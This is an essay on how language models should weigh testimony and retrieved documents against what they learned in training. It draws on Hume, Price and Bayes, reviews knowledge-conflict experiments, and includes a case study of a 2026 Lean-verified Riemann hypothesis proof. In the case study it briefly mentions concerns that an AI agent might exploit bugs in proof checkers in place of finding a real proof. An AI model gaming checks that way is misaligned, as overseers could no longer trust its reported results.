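Hume's example of an Indian prince fits a language model closely. The prince had never seen frost and refused to believe the first reports of it. Hume thought the prince reasoned soundly, but added that people from a hot climate cannot be sure what water does in a Moscow winter. Earman replies that the prince had seen vapour condense and molten metal harden as they cooled, and that this evidence should have been enough for him to give ice a small but positive probability.

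When judging events after its cutoff, a model is in the prince's position. If it recalls no case of an event, that is evidence about the years its training data covers, but may be only weak evidence about the following year. Trends in that data can help it judge whether something new is plausible, as the molten metal could have helped the prince.

### Price's newspaper

Richard Price, the minister and mathematician who had Bayes' work published posthumously, replied to Hume in a 1767 essay that Earman reprints. He observed that newspapers mostly print uncommon facts. Suppose a newspaper is right two times in three and prints nine such facts, for example that someone is still alive in their hundredth year, that lightning has killed someone, or that a woman has had triplets. Each of these is rarer than a newspaper error, so Price thought Hume's method would have us reject all nine, even though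 six are true by assumption.

Price also pointed out that we believe an ordinary report of which lottery number won, even though the odds against any particular number are enormous. He concluded that improbability alone does not weaken testimony, so if a witness with no motive to lie is wrong one time in ten, whatever the witness reports has a 90% chance of being true.

This is right about the lottery but wrong as a general rule, as Earman shows using examples that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later analysed. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, and a witness who is wrong 10% of the time reports that ticket 79 won. The prior probability that it won is 1 in 1,000. But a mistaken witness could have named any of 999 wrong tickets, so the chance of hearing "79" when another ticket won is only about 0.01%. This low false-report rate exactly cancels the low prior, so the probability that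 ticket 79 won is 90%, however many tickets there are.

A second example replaces the lottery with an urn that holds one white ball and 999 black ones. The witness reports that someone drew the white ball. The prior is again 1 in 1,000 and the error rate is again 10%, but a witness who misidentifies a black ball can only call it white, so all of these errors produce the same report.

| Report | Chance of this report if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is true |
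|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 79 won, with errors spread evenly over the tickets | 0.01% | About 9,000 | 90% |
| Ticket 79 won, but the witness names 79 whenever wrong | 10% | 9 | 0.9% |
| Someone drew the white ball | 10% | 9 | 0.9% |

The middle row could describe a witness who has bet on ticket 79. The event is no less probable than before, but a false report of it is about a thousand times more likely.

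Many details in the news are like the lottery example. The exact vote count in an election is very improbable in advance, but that gives a reader no reason to doubt it. A report that a head of state has died is more like the urn example, because a mistaken or dishonest source has an obvious false claim to make.

Price's newspaper example also shows two ways a model can calculate how likely a reported event is. It can combine the event's prior probability with the source's false-report rate, or it can use the share of the newspaper's stories of this kind that turn out to be true. Price's figure of two in three is such a share, so it already accounts for how rare the events are. A model that has this share should use it directly, because lowering it for the event's improbability would count that improbability twice. Earman finds the same mistake in Hume, who tells the reader to weigh the testimony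 against the miracle and then subtract the weaker side from the stronger.

Starting from the report is often easier, because a model is more likely to have learned how often a news agency's business stories prove accurate than how often the agency invents an event. But the accuracy rate must come from similar stories, because a newspaper's record on triplets and lightning is a poor guide to its accuracy on a resurrection.

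### Surprise and invention

A source's false-report rate therefore depends on the kind of claim. The same newspaper might wrongly report a new chief executive at 0.1% of companies, but wrongly report an engagement for 5% of celebrity couples. Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that two young people of equal rank in a country town could hardly meet twice before the neighbours said they would marry, so sensible people waited for better evidence. These reports were unreliable, even though weddings are common, because people liked spreading them.

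Price made a similar observation about the lottery. Readers would believe at once that number 1,500 was the first drawn, but would hesitate over number 1. The two are equally improbable, but someone inventing a result for amusement would be more likely to choose number 1. He also imagined a group of people who had bet on a certain number. They should doubt a messenger who announced that number if he knew about the bet, but believe a stranger who announced it without having heard of the bet. A model can judge a page in the same way, by whether its author would have had a reason to publish this particular claim if it were false.

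Surprise alone is a poor guide to whether a report is true. Editors choose stories partly because they are surprising, so true reports surprise readers too. Even more of them will surprise a model reading about events after its cutoff, because it has missed what happened in between. Suppose that 2% of the reports a model retrieves are invented, and that 90% of these would surprise it. If the model is reading about a fast-moving field a year after its cutoff, perhaps 60% of the true reports would surprise it as well, and a surprising report would have only a 3% chance of being invented. A well-informed reader of this morning's local news might be surprised by just 5% of the true reports. If the other figures stayed the same, a report that surprised this reader would have a 27% chance of being invented.

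Hume's own list of warning signs is more useful. He grows suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, when they are few or of doubtful character, when they have an interest in what they claim, and when they hesitate or insist too strongly. Each of these should be more common with false reports than with true ones, which is what gives evidence its force under Bayes' rule. (Which signs models actually respond to is a separate, experimental question.)

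### Does trust need independent grounds?

To use Bayes' rule, a model needs a likelihood ratio for the source, but it often retrieves pages from unfamiliar sites. Philosophers disagree about what a reader should assume in that situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divides them into reductionists, who hold that we can justify relying on testimony by using other sources of knowledge such as perception, memory and inference, and anti-reductionists, who hold that testimony justifies belief in its own right, as perception does.

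Hume's second step, that only experience entitles us to trust witnesses, is the classic reductionist position. Elizabeth Fricker defends a more modest one, that a listener needs grounds for thinking the speaker is trustworthy on this occasion but need not prove that people are generally reliable.

C. A. J. Coady argued against Hume that nobody has personally checked enough reports to establish that reports are usually true. Most of what we call checking is comparing one report with others. The objection is stronger for a language model, because almost everything it learned about a newspaper's accuracy came from other texts. If it had to establish that reports are reliable without relying on other reports, it could believe almost nothing.

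Fricker's version is more practical. Before relying on an unfamiliar page, the model should look for specific reasons to trust it, such as a publisher with a known record, an author in a position to know, or agreement with pages that do not depend on this one. It can also make a few checks without trusting another source, such as redoing a page's arithmetic or, if it has the tools, running a program.

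Anti-reductionists treat trust as the default. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held a principle of credulity, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Social Epistemology* describes as the right to trust the word of others. In modern times, Coady and Tyler Burge have defended this approach. Burge argues that we are entitled to accept what another person presents as true unless we have stronger reasons not to, which philosophers call defeaters.

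On this view, a model may believe a school's web page about its head teacher unless it notices a reason for doubt, such as a contradictory page or a label marking the site as satire. This takes little computation and is usually right. But Reid paired his principle with another, that people naturally tend to tell the truth, and search results are not a fair sample of what people naturally say, because some people write pages to mislead search engines and models. Trusting by default is therefore easier to defend for a school's site than for an anonymous page on a subject that attracts fraud.

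In Bayesian terms, the two camps disagree about what likelihood ratio to give a report from an unknown source. Fricker would keep it near 1 until the reader has grounds for trust, so a claim that had a 10% probability before the report would stay at about 10%. Burge would start well above 1, and if the default were 19, the same claim would rise to 68%. Reading a few more pages about the source will usually bring the two estimates together. If the model can't find any, it should flag the claim and name the source, which is compatible with either view.

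A related dispute is over how laypeople should treat an expert's beliefs. Linda Zagzebski argues that the fact that an authority believes something should replace a layperson's own reasons, because the authority is more likely to be right and a layperson who mixes in weaker reasons will only do worse. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) and elsewhere, Jennifer Lackey instead treats an expert's word as one more piece of evidence to be weighed with the rest. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, she considers experts who abuse their position. If a patient's own reasons no longer count once the doctor has spoken, a patient whom the doctor is harming has no means of noticing it.

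On Zagzebski's view, a model should drop its remembered answer once a real authority has contradicted it, which has some appeal because a model's memory is often out of date. Lackey's view fits Bayes' rule, in which the prior always stays in the calculation. The two views hardly differ when the source is very reliable. A likelihood ratio of a million raises a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 99%, so the model's own doubts barely matter. The views give different results when the authority is wrong or somebody is impersonating it. Suppose a page carries a health agency's name and gives ten times the usual dose of a drug. A model that lets the page replace everything it learned about the drug will repeat the dose, while a model that still counts what it learned will suspect an error or a forgery. Lackey's rule is safer because a model can rarely be certain who wrote a page.

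### The Riemann hypothesis in November 2026

The hardest test for these ideas is a true report that closely resembles a long series of false ones. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on a single line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it while working with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to have proved it every year and almost all of them are wrong.

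A model that learned about those failures has something like Hume's uniform experience. If it concludes that every announcement of a proof is false, it gives this one a probability of zero, and no evidence can change its answer. Laplace's rule of succession, which Earman derives from Bayes' work, avoids this by giving the next attempt a probability of 1/(n + 2) of succeeding after n failures in a row. If there had been 998 earlier announcements, all wrong, the next one would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, which is low but can rise with evidence.

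The starting probability also depends on which earlier attempts the model counts as similar. Most of the earlier announcements did not come from professional number theorists working with a frontier AI model, and OpenAI had already released a solution to another famous problem, Navier–Stokes, in September, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). A starting probability of 1 in 1,000 is therefore pessimistic.

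Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Such a proof can still fail if the code doesn't compile, relies on an extra assumption, proves a different theorem from the one announced, or passes only because of a bug in the program that checks it. Outsiders tested for each of these problems within about a day.

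The table combines their results with the pessimistic starting point. The percentages are illustrative, and each applies to proofs that have passed the rows above.

| Evidence | Probability if the proof is right | Probability if it is wrong | Chance that the proof is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone announces a proof | – | – | 0.1% |
| The author is a professional number theorist | 50% | 5% | 1% |
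| The code compiles for other people, with no extra assumptions | 100% | 1% | 50% |
| The theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis | 100% | 5% | 95% |
| Separately written checkers accept the proof | 100% | 1% | 99.95% |
| News outlets repeat that experts have confirmed it | 95% | 95% | 99.95% |

On the evening of the announcement, Sutherland (2026) posted results of computer checks from MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules of the proof had compiled without errors, and its main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two independently written checkers had accepted the full proof, one of them in under 28 minutes. Sutherland also listed two checks that were still running, which is a sign of careful reporting.

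The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Two separate tools had confirmed that its theorem matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had vetted beforehand. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared their "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

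Using several checkers applies the rule about independent witnesses. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that a bug in one checker will hopefully be absent from another. Running the same checker a hundred times would not give this protection. During 2026, people had worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being told to, but AI models had become very good at finding bugs, including some in Lean's checkers. The Lean community used checkers written by different people in different programming languages, and two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

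Once a computer has checked the proof, people only need to judge whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026) raised this question on the first day, in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Mathlib's definition answered it, because specialists had examined that definition before anyone had a proof to defend. Experts who sign their names also risk their reputations, which is one of Hume's conditions for good witnesses.

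Their independence also matters. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and so had an interest in the result, and Sutherland ran his checks using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. On its own, this shared link to Anthropic could be a common source of error, but the checkers are ordinary programs, and dozens of other people repeated the compilation.

Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) and The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) both appeared on November 23. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Guardian and the Lean community's statement. Reporters who relay the experts' verdict add almost no mathematical evidence, so the last row of the table leaves the probability unchanged.

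The coverage does help guard against a hoax. A model normally reads about the checks instead of running them, so someone could in principle invent the whole episode, including the checkers. But it would be hard to forge several established outlets, an MIT mathematician's page, the Lean community's own site and Breitner's blog together, so the coverage is good evidence that the experts made their statement. The checks then give the model good reason to believe the statement is right.

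The result depends on the starting point, and the same table ends at 67% if it starts at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000. But the table's figures are cautious. They give a wrong proof that has passed every earlier test a 1% chance of also passing all the separately written checkers, including the two with formal proofs of their own. Williams points out that by then an error would have required every checking program to fail.

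A model's answer should also have changed within a day. Yates summed up the announcement on November 20 as "huge news, if true", which was right while the proof was still being checked. A model searching that afternoon should have described the proof as a serious but unconfirmed claim, and by the following evening it should have accepted the proof.

Pages from both days are still on the web, and a page with a later date may not have later information. *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026), an AI-assisted summary based on a single article, is dated November 24. It says researchers still need to establish whether the code captures the full claim, although the Lean community had confirmed the match for the Riemann hypothesis three days earlier. A model that trusted the newest result would have gone back to doubting a theorem that Alpöge had already proved.

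## What do models do when a document contradicts what they learned?

Bayes' rule describes how much a model should change its answer when a document contradicts it. To measure how much models actually change their answers, researchers mostly ask a question without a document, to find the model's remembered answer, then ask again with a document that gives a different one. In early experiments, some models usually kept their remembered answer while others almost always dropped it. Much of this difference came from how the researchers wrote the documents.

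### Swapped names

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

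The model was T5, an older language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions from passages. They kept only the questions that it had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and counted how often it now gave the original answer, the substitute or something else. From the first two counts they calculated a score that later studies also use:

**memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)**

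T5 gave the original answer up to 75% of the time after fine-tuning on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, and up to 20% of the time after fine-tuning on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Larger versions relied on memory more. On questions from the fine-tuning data, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% for a version with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

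In these results, T5 seemed to favour memory over the passages mostly because it was repeating answers from its fine-tuning data. The version fine-tuned on Natural Questions had a ratio of about 30% on questions from that data, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers weren't in it. Fine-tuning had also taught T5 to ignore passages, and it relied more on memory when fewer of the passages it was trained on contained the answer.

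Longpre and colleagues counted the substitute as the right answer, because they wanted systems to keep up with changing facts. They made an exception for nonsensical swaps, such as a person's name in place of a date, which they thought might give a model good reason to doubt the passage. When they replaced a number or date with a name or place, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

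### Well-written contradictions

Swapping a name in a passage can leave clues that the text was altered. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." when a passage described London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. They suspected that models were reacting to the clumsy editing, so they had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch.

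The researchers first asked each of eight models a question and had it write a paragraph supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent paragraph supporting a different answer. A separate model checked that each paragraph supported the intended answer. The researchers also showed each model its own paragraph and dropped the question if the model changed its answer, because that meant its memory was not firm. In the main test, the models chose between the remembered answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain".

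The table gives the memorization ratio for questions about facts such as a film's producer or a country's capital.

| Passages supporting memory | Passages opposing it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4% | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 43% | 65% |
| 2 | 2 | 63% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 86% | 91% |

When every passage contradicted the answer GPT-4 remembered from training, it abandoned that answer about nine times in ten. When one passage supported the remembered answer, GPT-4 gave that answer half the time, even if two other passages contradicted it.

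Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but some of it is reasonable. When two equally good passages disagree, they cancel out, and under Bayes' rule the model should keep its prior belief. The effect of passage order is harder to defend. Google's PaLM 2 kept its remembered answer 39% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72% when it came second. ChatGPT instead leaned slightly towards the first passage.

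Other studies also found that models rarely ignore good documents. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) repeated the name-swapping experiment with a system trained to read many passages at once. The system's memorization ratio was below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on a trivia dataset.

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, reversed the usual set-up by taking questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory and supplying a real document with the right answer. Across six datasets, three open models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1 to 6.2% of cases. They gave a different wrong answer to about a fifth of the questions, so misreading the document was a much more common problem than repeating the wrong answer from memory.

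Models rarely kept a wrong answer that the document contradicted, but they were 1 to 11 percentage points more likely to do so if that answer also appeared in the document. For example, one question asked for the main performer at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show. The document named Coldplay, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, but the model had remembered Beyoncé and kept that answer. Even adding the wrong answer after the words "Unrelated text" raised the rate at which one small model kept it from 0.4% to 12% on one dataset.

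This matters for superseded facts, because an article about a change usually names both people. A report that Anna Reyes has replaced Tom Hale as head teacher contains the name "Tom Hale", so it gives a model an opportunity to make this mistake. (Experiments on facts that really changed are a separate subject.)

### True and false documents in one test

Kortukov and colleagues' documents were all correct, so a model could score perfectly by believing everything it read. A test with only false documents would have a similar flaw, since a model could pass by ignoring them all. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) therefore included both correct and false documents in *ClashEval*. They used GPT-4o to write nearly 1,300 questions from web pages about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They then made altered copies of each page by multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifting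 years, or replacing names with similar, fictitious or comical ones.

The table shows how often six models gave the document's answer when exactly one of the two sources was right.

| Model | Followed a wrong document when memory was right | Followed a right document when memory was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
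| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

According to the paper's abstract, models gave up correct knowledge over 60% of the time, but only two of the six did. The difference between how often a model accepted correct documents and how often it accepted wrong ones is more informative than either rate alone. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, but Opus accepted only half as many wrong ones, so it was better at telling correct documents from wrong ones.

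Models followed a document less often when the document's answer was further from the truth. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation in adults. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, then corrected itself to 30 mg when given a page with that figure. When altered versions of the page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg, but when one gave 45 mg, it answered 45 mg.

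Comparing a page with memory in this way catches large errors, such as a dose with an extra zero. It is less reliable for moderate errors, and it depends on the memory being roughly right.

The test itself contains errors. One of the paper's sample questions gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for the men's 10,000 metres in speed skating, which would require a speed of over 700 kilometres an hour. Errors like this are a risk when a language model writes the questions.

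### Using the model's confidence

Wu and colleagues also found that models followed documents less often when they were confident in their remembered answer. They measured confidence from token probabilities, the probabilities that the model gave to each token (word or word fragment) of its answer. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, averaging the logarithms and converting back gives:

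**confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)**

Taking the nth root keeps answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. The score measures how strongly the model favours this wording over others, so it is only a rough guide to whether the answer is true. For every 10-point increase in the model's confidence in its remembered answer, it was 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject.

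The researchers used this to choose between memory and document. They had the model answer once without the document and once with it, then kept the answer with the higher confidence. Suppose a model correctly remembers the olanzapine limit as 30 mg but reads the page altered to 45 mg, with these illustrative probabilities:

| | Probability of the number | Probability of "mg" | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
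| From memory: 30 mg | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| With the page: 45 mg | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The simple rule picks 45 mg, which is wrong. Copying from a page nearly always gives high probabilities, so 0.94 may be ordinary for an answer based on a document, while 0.83 may be high for an answer from memory. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried comparing percentiles. If 0.83 is higher than 75% of the model's answers from memory, and 0.94 is higher than only 20% of its answers with documents, the model keeps 30 mg.

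With this correction, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%. In a test where half of the documents were wrong, the rate at which it followed a wrong document fell from 30% to 11%, but the rate at which it stuck with a wrong answer from memory rose from 2% to 8.5%.

The value of the trade depends on how many documents are wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that they included far more wrong documents than a normal search would return. Suppose GPT-4o read 100 documents that contradicted its memory, and 90 of them were right. At the measured rates, it would make about 10 of these errors without the correction and 17 with it. The correction helps only if more than about a quarter of the contradicting documents are wrong.

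The share of wrong documents is probably much lower than that when a model reads ordinary news sites about changeable facts a year after its cutoff. A model's confidence also doesn't reflect changes since training. It might be very sure that someone is a company's chief executive when that person left last month. The method would work better if it lowered the model's confidence more for facts that change more often.

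### Facts that change

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *DYNAMICQA* that models accept documents less readily on facts that change often, though one would hope for the opposite. Augenstein, who took part in that work, later highlighted the result in a keynote lecture.

They called facts static if nobody had edited them in Wikidata and temporal if people had edited them several times. They also included disputed facts, on which Wikipedia editors had repeatedly reversed one another's edits. For static and temporal facts, the model read either the real Wikipedia extract or a copy with a similar name in place of the answer. The table shows how often a document led the model to give an answer that it had not given from memory.

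| Kind of fact | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 78% | 71% | 61% |
| Temporal | 61% | 52% | 45% |
| Disputed | 64% | 63% | 60% |

The researchers attribute this to intra-memory conflict, which they think makes it harder for a document to change a model's answer. The number of edits predicted resistance better than the fact's popularity did, though both were weak predictors.

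If this holds generally, models resist documents most where their memory is least reliable, but the evidence is thin. All three models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, and from memory they answered only 7 to 13% of the static and temporal questions correctly. On temporal facts, documents persuaded the models 17 to 19 percentage points less often, but the models repeated their old answer at most about 3 points more often. Most of the difference therefore came from answers that matched neither the document nor the old answer, which may reflect harder questions or passages. Wikidata edits also include corrections and tidying, so a frequently edited fact may never have changed in the world.

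A 2026 study of newer models found that popularity predicted models' resistance to contradicting documents, but the number of edits did not. This may differ from *DYNAMICQA*'s result because Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to the particular fact, while the newer study counted edits to everything recorded about the person or work. Jeripity Venkata, the newer study's author, instead suggests that its sample held mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film, while *DYNAMICQA* included changing ones. That explanation is less likely because both studies took these questions from PopQA.

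### When the model answers first

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that earlier results disagreed because researchers had mixed together three situations. In the first, the model only reads a document. In the second, the conversation also contains the answer the model learned in training. In the third, the instructions tell the model which source to use.

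Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 PopQA questions. Each document was one confident sentence with a wrong answer, such as a false name for a film's director. The table shows how often the models gave the document's answer. The last column comes from a test on 100 of the questions.

| Model | Sentence alone | After stating its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
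| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

For the middle column, the model first answered from memory. It then received a message that presented the false sentence as coming from a new source that disagreed, and repeated the question. Claude and GPT-5.5 then followed the sentence about 14 percentage points less often. The effect was largest for well-known subjects, for which Claude followed it 72% of the time, compared with 95% for obscure ones. DeepSeek's figure is low partly because about a quarter of its replies hedged and gave neither answer.

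Telling the model what it had said earlier had less effect. When a single message stated the model's earlier answer and then gave the false sentence, GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98% of the time. Jeripity Venkata concludes that a model's own words create a real conflict when they appear in an earlier turn, but not when a user reports them. However, only the two-turn version included a statement that a source disagreed, and this difference in wording may have caused some of the extra caution.

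Answering first helps here because the new sentence is false. When a fact has changed since training, the same habit could make a model keep an outdated answer despite reading a correct page. Until someone tests this on changed facts, a model should probably search before answering a question about the present, or label its remembered answer as provisional.

Instructions had the largest effect. When told to rely only on the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude and GPT-5.5 almost never followed it. These results mainly measure obedience, because the instructions specified which source to use and the models did not have to judge the document.

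The near-100% rates in the first column include many cases where a model replaced a wrong answer or a guess, since accuracy from memory ranged from 40% for DeepSeek to 62% for GPT-5.5. Ignorance doesn't fully explain the rates, though. In the single-message version that mentioned the earlier answer, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence just as often on questions it had answered correctly.

The format is a more serious problem. The false sentence appeared in the user's message, directly before the question, with no publisher, date or address. A model could reasonably take this for a reading exercise and give the answer the user seemed to expect. The scoring also relied on names in the reply and had no separate category for a model that reported the sentence's claim and then questioned it.

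### How much depends on wording

*Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026) shows how much such details matter. The researchers tested 31 open models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, mainly on false statements about capital cities. In a typical prompt, they stated that the capital of Poland was London, then asked for Poland's capital.

Qwen3-14B never gave the real capital when asked a question in this plain form. When the researchers kept the same false statement but replaced the question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model completed it with the real capital 95% of the time. A researcher who tried only one of these wordings could have concluded that the false statement always misleads the model, or that it almost never does.

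Larger models tended to rely more on memory, as Longpre and colleagues had found, although this varied between model families. Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage made all 31 models more likely to follow it, by a median of 19 points. This supports Xie and colleagues' explanation of why their results differed from those of the name-swapping experiments.

In Pythia, an older family of models, stating the falsehood twice instead of once was enough to make models of every size follow it 85 to 97% of the time. The repetition added no evidence, so it should not have affected their answers.

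Post-training had no consistent effect. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it reduced reliance on memory by 13 points in Qwen3 but increased reliance by 21 points in the standard assistant versions of Ministral 3. The researchers also tested every model as a plain text predictor, without the usual chat format, and limited replies to about ten tokens. This made the models comparable but left those trained to reason too few tokens to do so. A current assistant can compare a claim with what it knows and search again, so these figures are a poor estimate of how often it would accept a document's claim that London is the capital of Poland.

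Researchers can also change how readily a model follows documents by adjusting its internal state. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a single direction in that state that controls whether the model answers from the document or from memory. Moving the state one way along this direction makes the document's answer more likely, and moving it the other way favours memory. A direction learned from simple factual conflicts also worked when models had to find the information in retrieved documents.

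Lou and colleagues interpret this direction as a general preference for outside information. If so, strengthening it should make a model accept more true claims and more false ones, without helping the model tell them apart.

### When following a document is right

*Memory vs. Context?* contains a false claim and a true one that both contradict what a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final learned. Its test prompts state that London is the capital of Poland, and its introduction mentions that Spain beat Argentina in the final. The model should resist the first claim and defer to the second, and it can tell them apart by how often such facts change. Capitals almost never change, while the World Cup title is contested every four years, so the model needs only ordinary evidence to accept that Spain won.

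Most of these experiments used contradictions like the one about Poland. Researchers took a stable fact, invented a different answer and counted how often models adopted it. In that setting, a model that follows 99% of documents answers wrongly nearly every time its memory was right. If the documents were accurate reports of changes since the cutoff, the same 99% would be excellent. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model would have resisted a false report, or whether it even considered that a report might be false.

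The experiments show that current models can usually use an answer from a document even when it contradicts what they learned in training. When a model fails to do so, the cause is therefore unlikely to be a general inability to override training. The experiments also show that many models will repeat a plain falsehood if the prompt looks like a reading exercise, which is a weakness when anyone can write the page. But they don't measure how well a model recognises that the world has changed, because most of them didn't involve a real change.

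ClashEval's news questions come closest to testing how models treat claims about the present. They were about stories from March 2024. The six models answered 6 to 11% of them correctly from memory and 91 to 97% when given the right article. The answers were routine numerical details, such as the points a basketball player scored in one game. A model might accept all of these and still reject a report that a famous mathematical problem had been solved.

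Synthetic tests may also give a misleading picture of how often models ignore documents. Augenstein's group compared them with a dataset of real claims and web pages. Direct contradictions were rarer in the real data, and models' answers moved away from a document's content less often. Models made more use of pages published after the claim in question and of pages from fact-checkers, possibly because fact-checkers write directly and assertively. References to outside sources made little difference. Favouring later pages is sensible when facts change, but false pages can also be assertive.

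## Why do models give outdated answers when the right page has been found?

In most of the experiments above, the researchers gave the model a document directly. A model that searches the web has to write a query, choose which results to open, and find the answer among pages that may disagree. It can go wrong at any of these steps and give an outdated answer, even when the right page is in its search results.

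### One search and no pages opened

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna that the date was August 8, 2026, and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing PayPal's website. The answer was out of date, because Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on March 1.

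PayPal had announced the change on February 3, as Estrada (2026) reported in Fortune the next day. Luna's training data runs to February 16, so it may have included the first reports. The query probably made the error more likely because it contained Chriss's name and covered only PayPal's own site, which favoured old company pages about him. A search for "PayPal CEO" would have tested the claim better.

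Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts like this one, all of which changed after February 16, 2026. They include 62 changes to drug labels, 52 facts about company finances, 47 athletes' transfers to new clubs and 43 deaths. The rest are changes of senior company officers and new classifications of chemicals. For each fact, they recorded an outdated value and a current one. They then asked about it in several ways, such as an open question or a claim to check, and stated the date every time.

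In one setting, Luna used OpenAI's own web search, much as it would in ordinary use. Luna matters because OpenAI made it the default for free users (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). In the other setting, Luna and five open models chose from a fixed list of ten search results for each question. One open model ran both with and without reasoning, making six open configurations. Every list included a page with the right answer, to rule out a failed search as the cause of a wrong answer.

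| Model | Correct answers to open questions | Searches that ended with no page opened |
|---|---|---|
| Luna, own search | 93.5% | 53.6% |
| Luna, fixed list | 91.8% | 9.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 13.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.4% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 89.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.8% | 76.0% |

Search clearly works for questions of this kind, since Luna answered only 23% of the open questions correctly without it. The percentages leave out replies in which a model declined to answer, which makes the weakest model look better than it is. Qwen3-8B's 85.8% comes from 155 answers, while GLM-5.3-Flash gave 213.

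The remaining errors were more common when a model read only the snippets. Across all prompt types in the fixed-list setting, 6.4% of answers from snippets alone were outdated, versus 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. The difference was largest for sports, where the open models gave outdated answers 20.2% of the time from snippets alone and 2.1% of the time (one answer in 48) when they cited an opened page.

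The snippets help explain this. For the athletes, the current club appeared in at least one snippet 72% of the time, and the old club 70% of the time. A model that reads only snippets will often see both names and have little basis for choosing between them. For the drug labels, the snippets contained the new information only 8% of the time, so the model had to open the page or guess.

Part of the difference between 6.4% and 1.3% may come from the models themselves rather than how often they opened pages, because Qwen3-8B opened the fewest pages and was the least accurate. Relying on snippets is also not always a mistake. With its own search, Luna opened a page less than half the time but was slightly more accurate than with the fixed list.

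### Putting the page in the prompt

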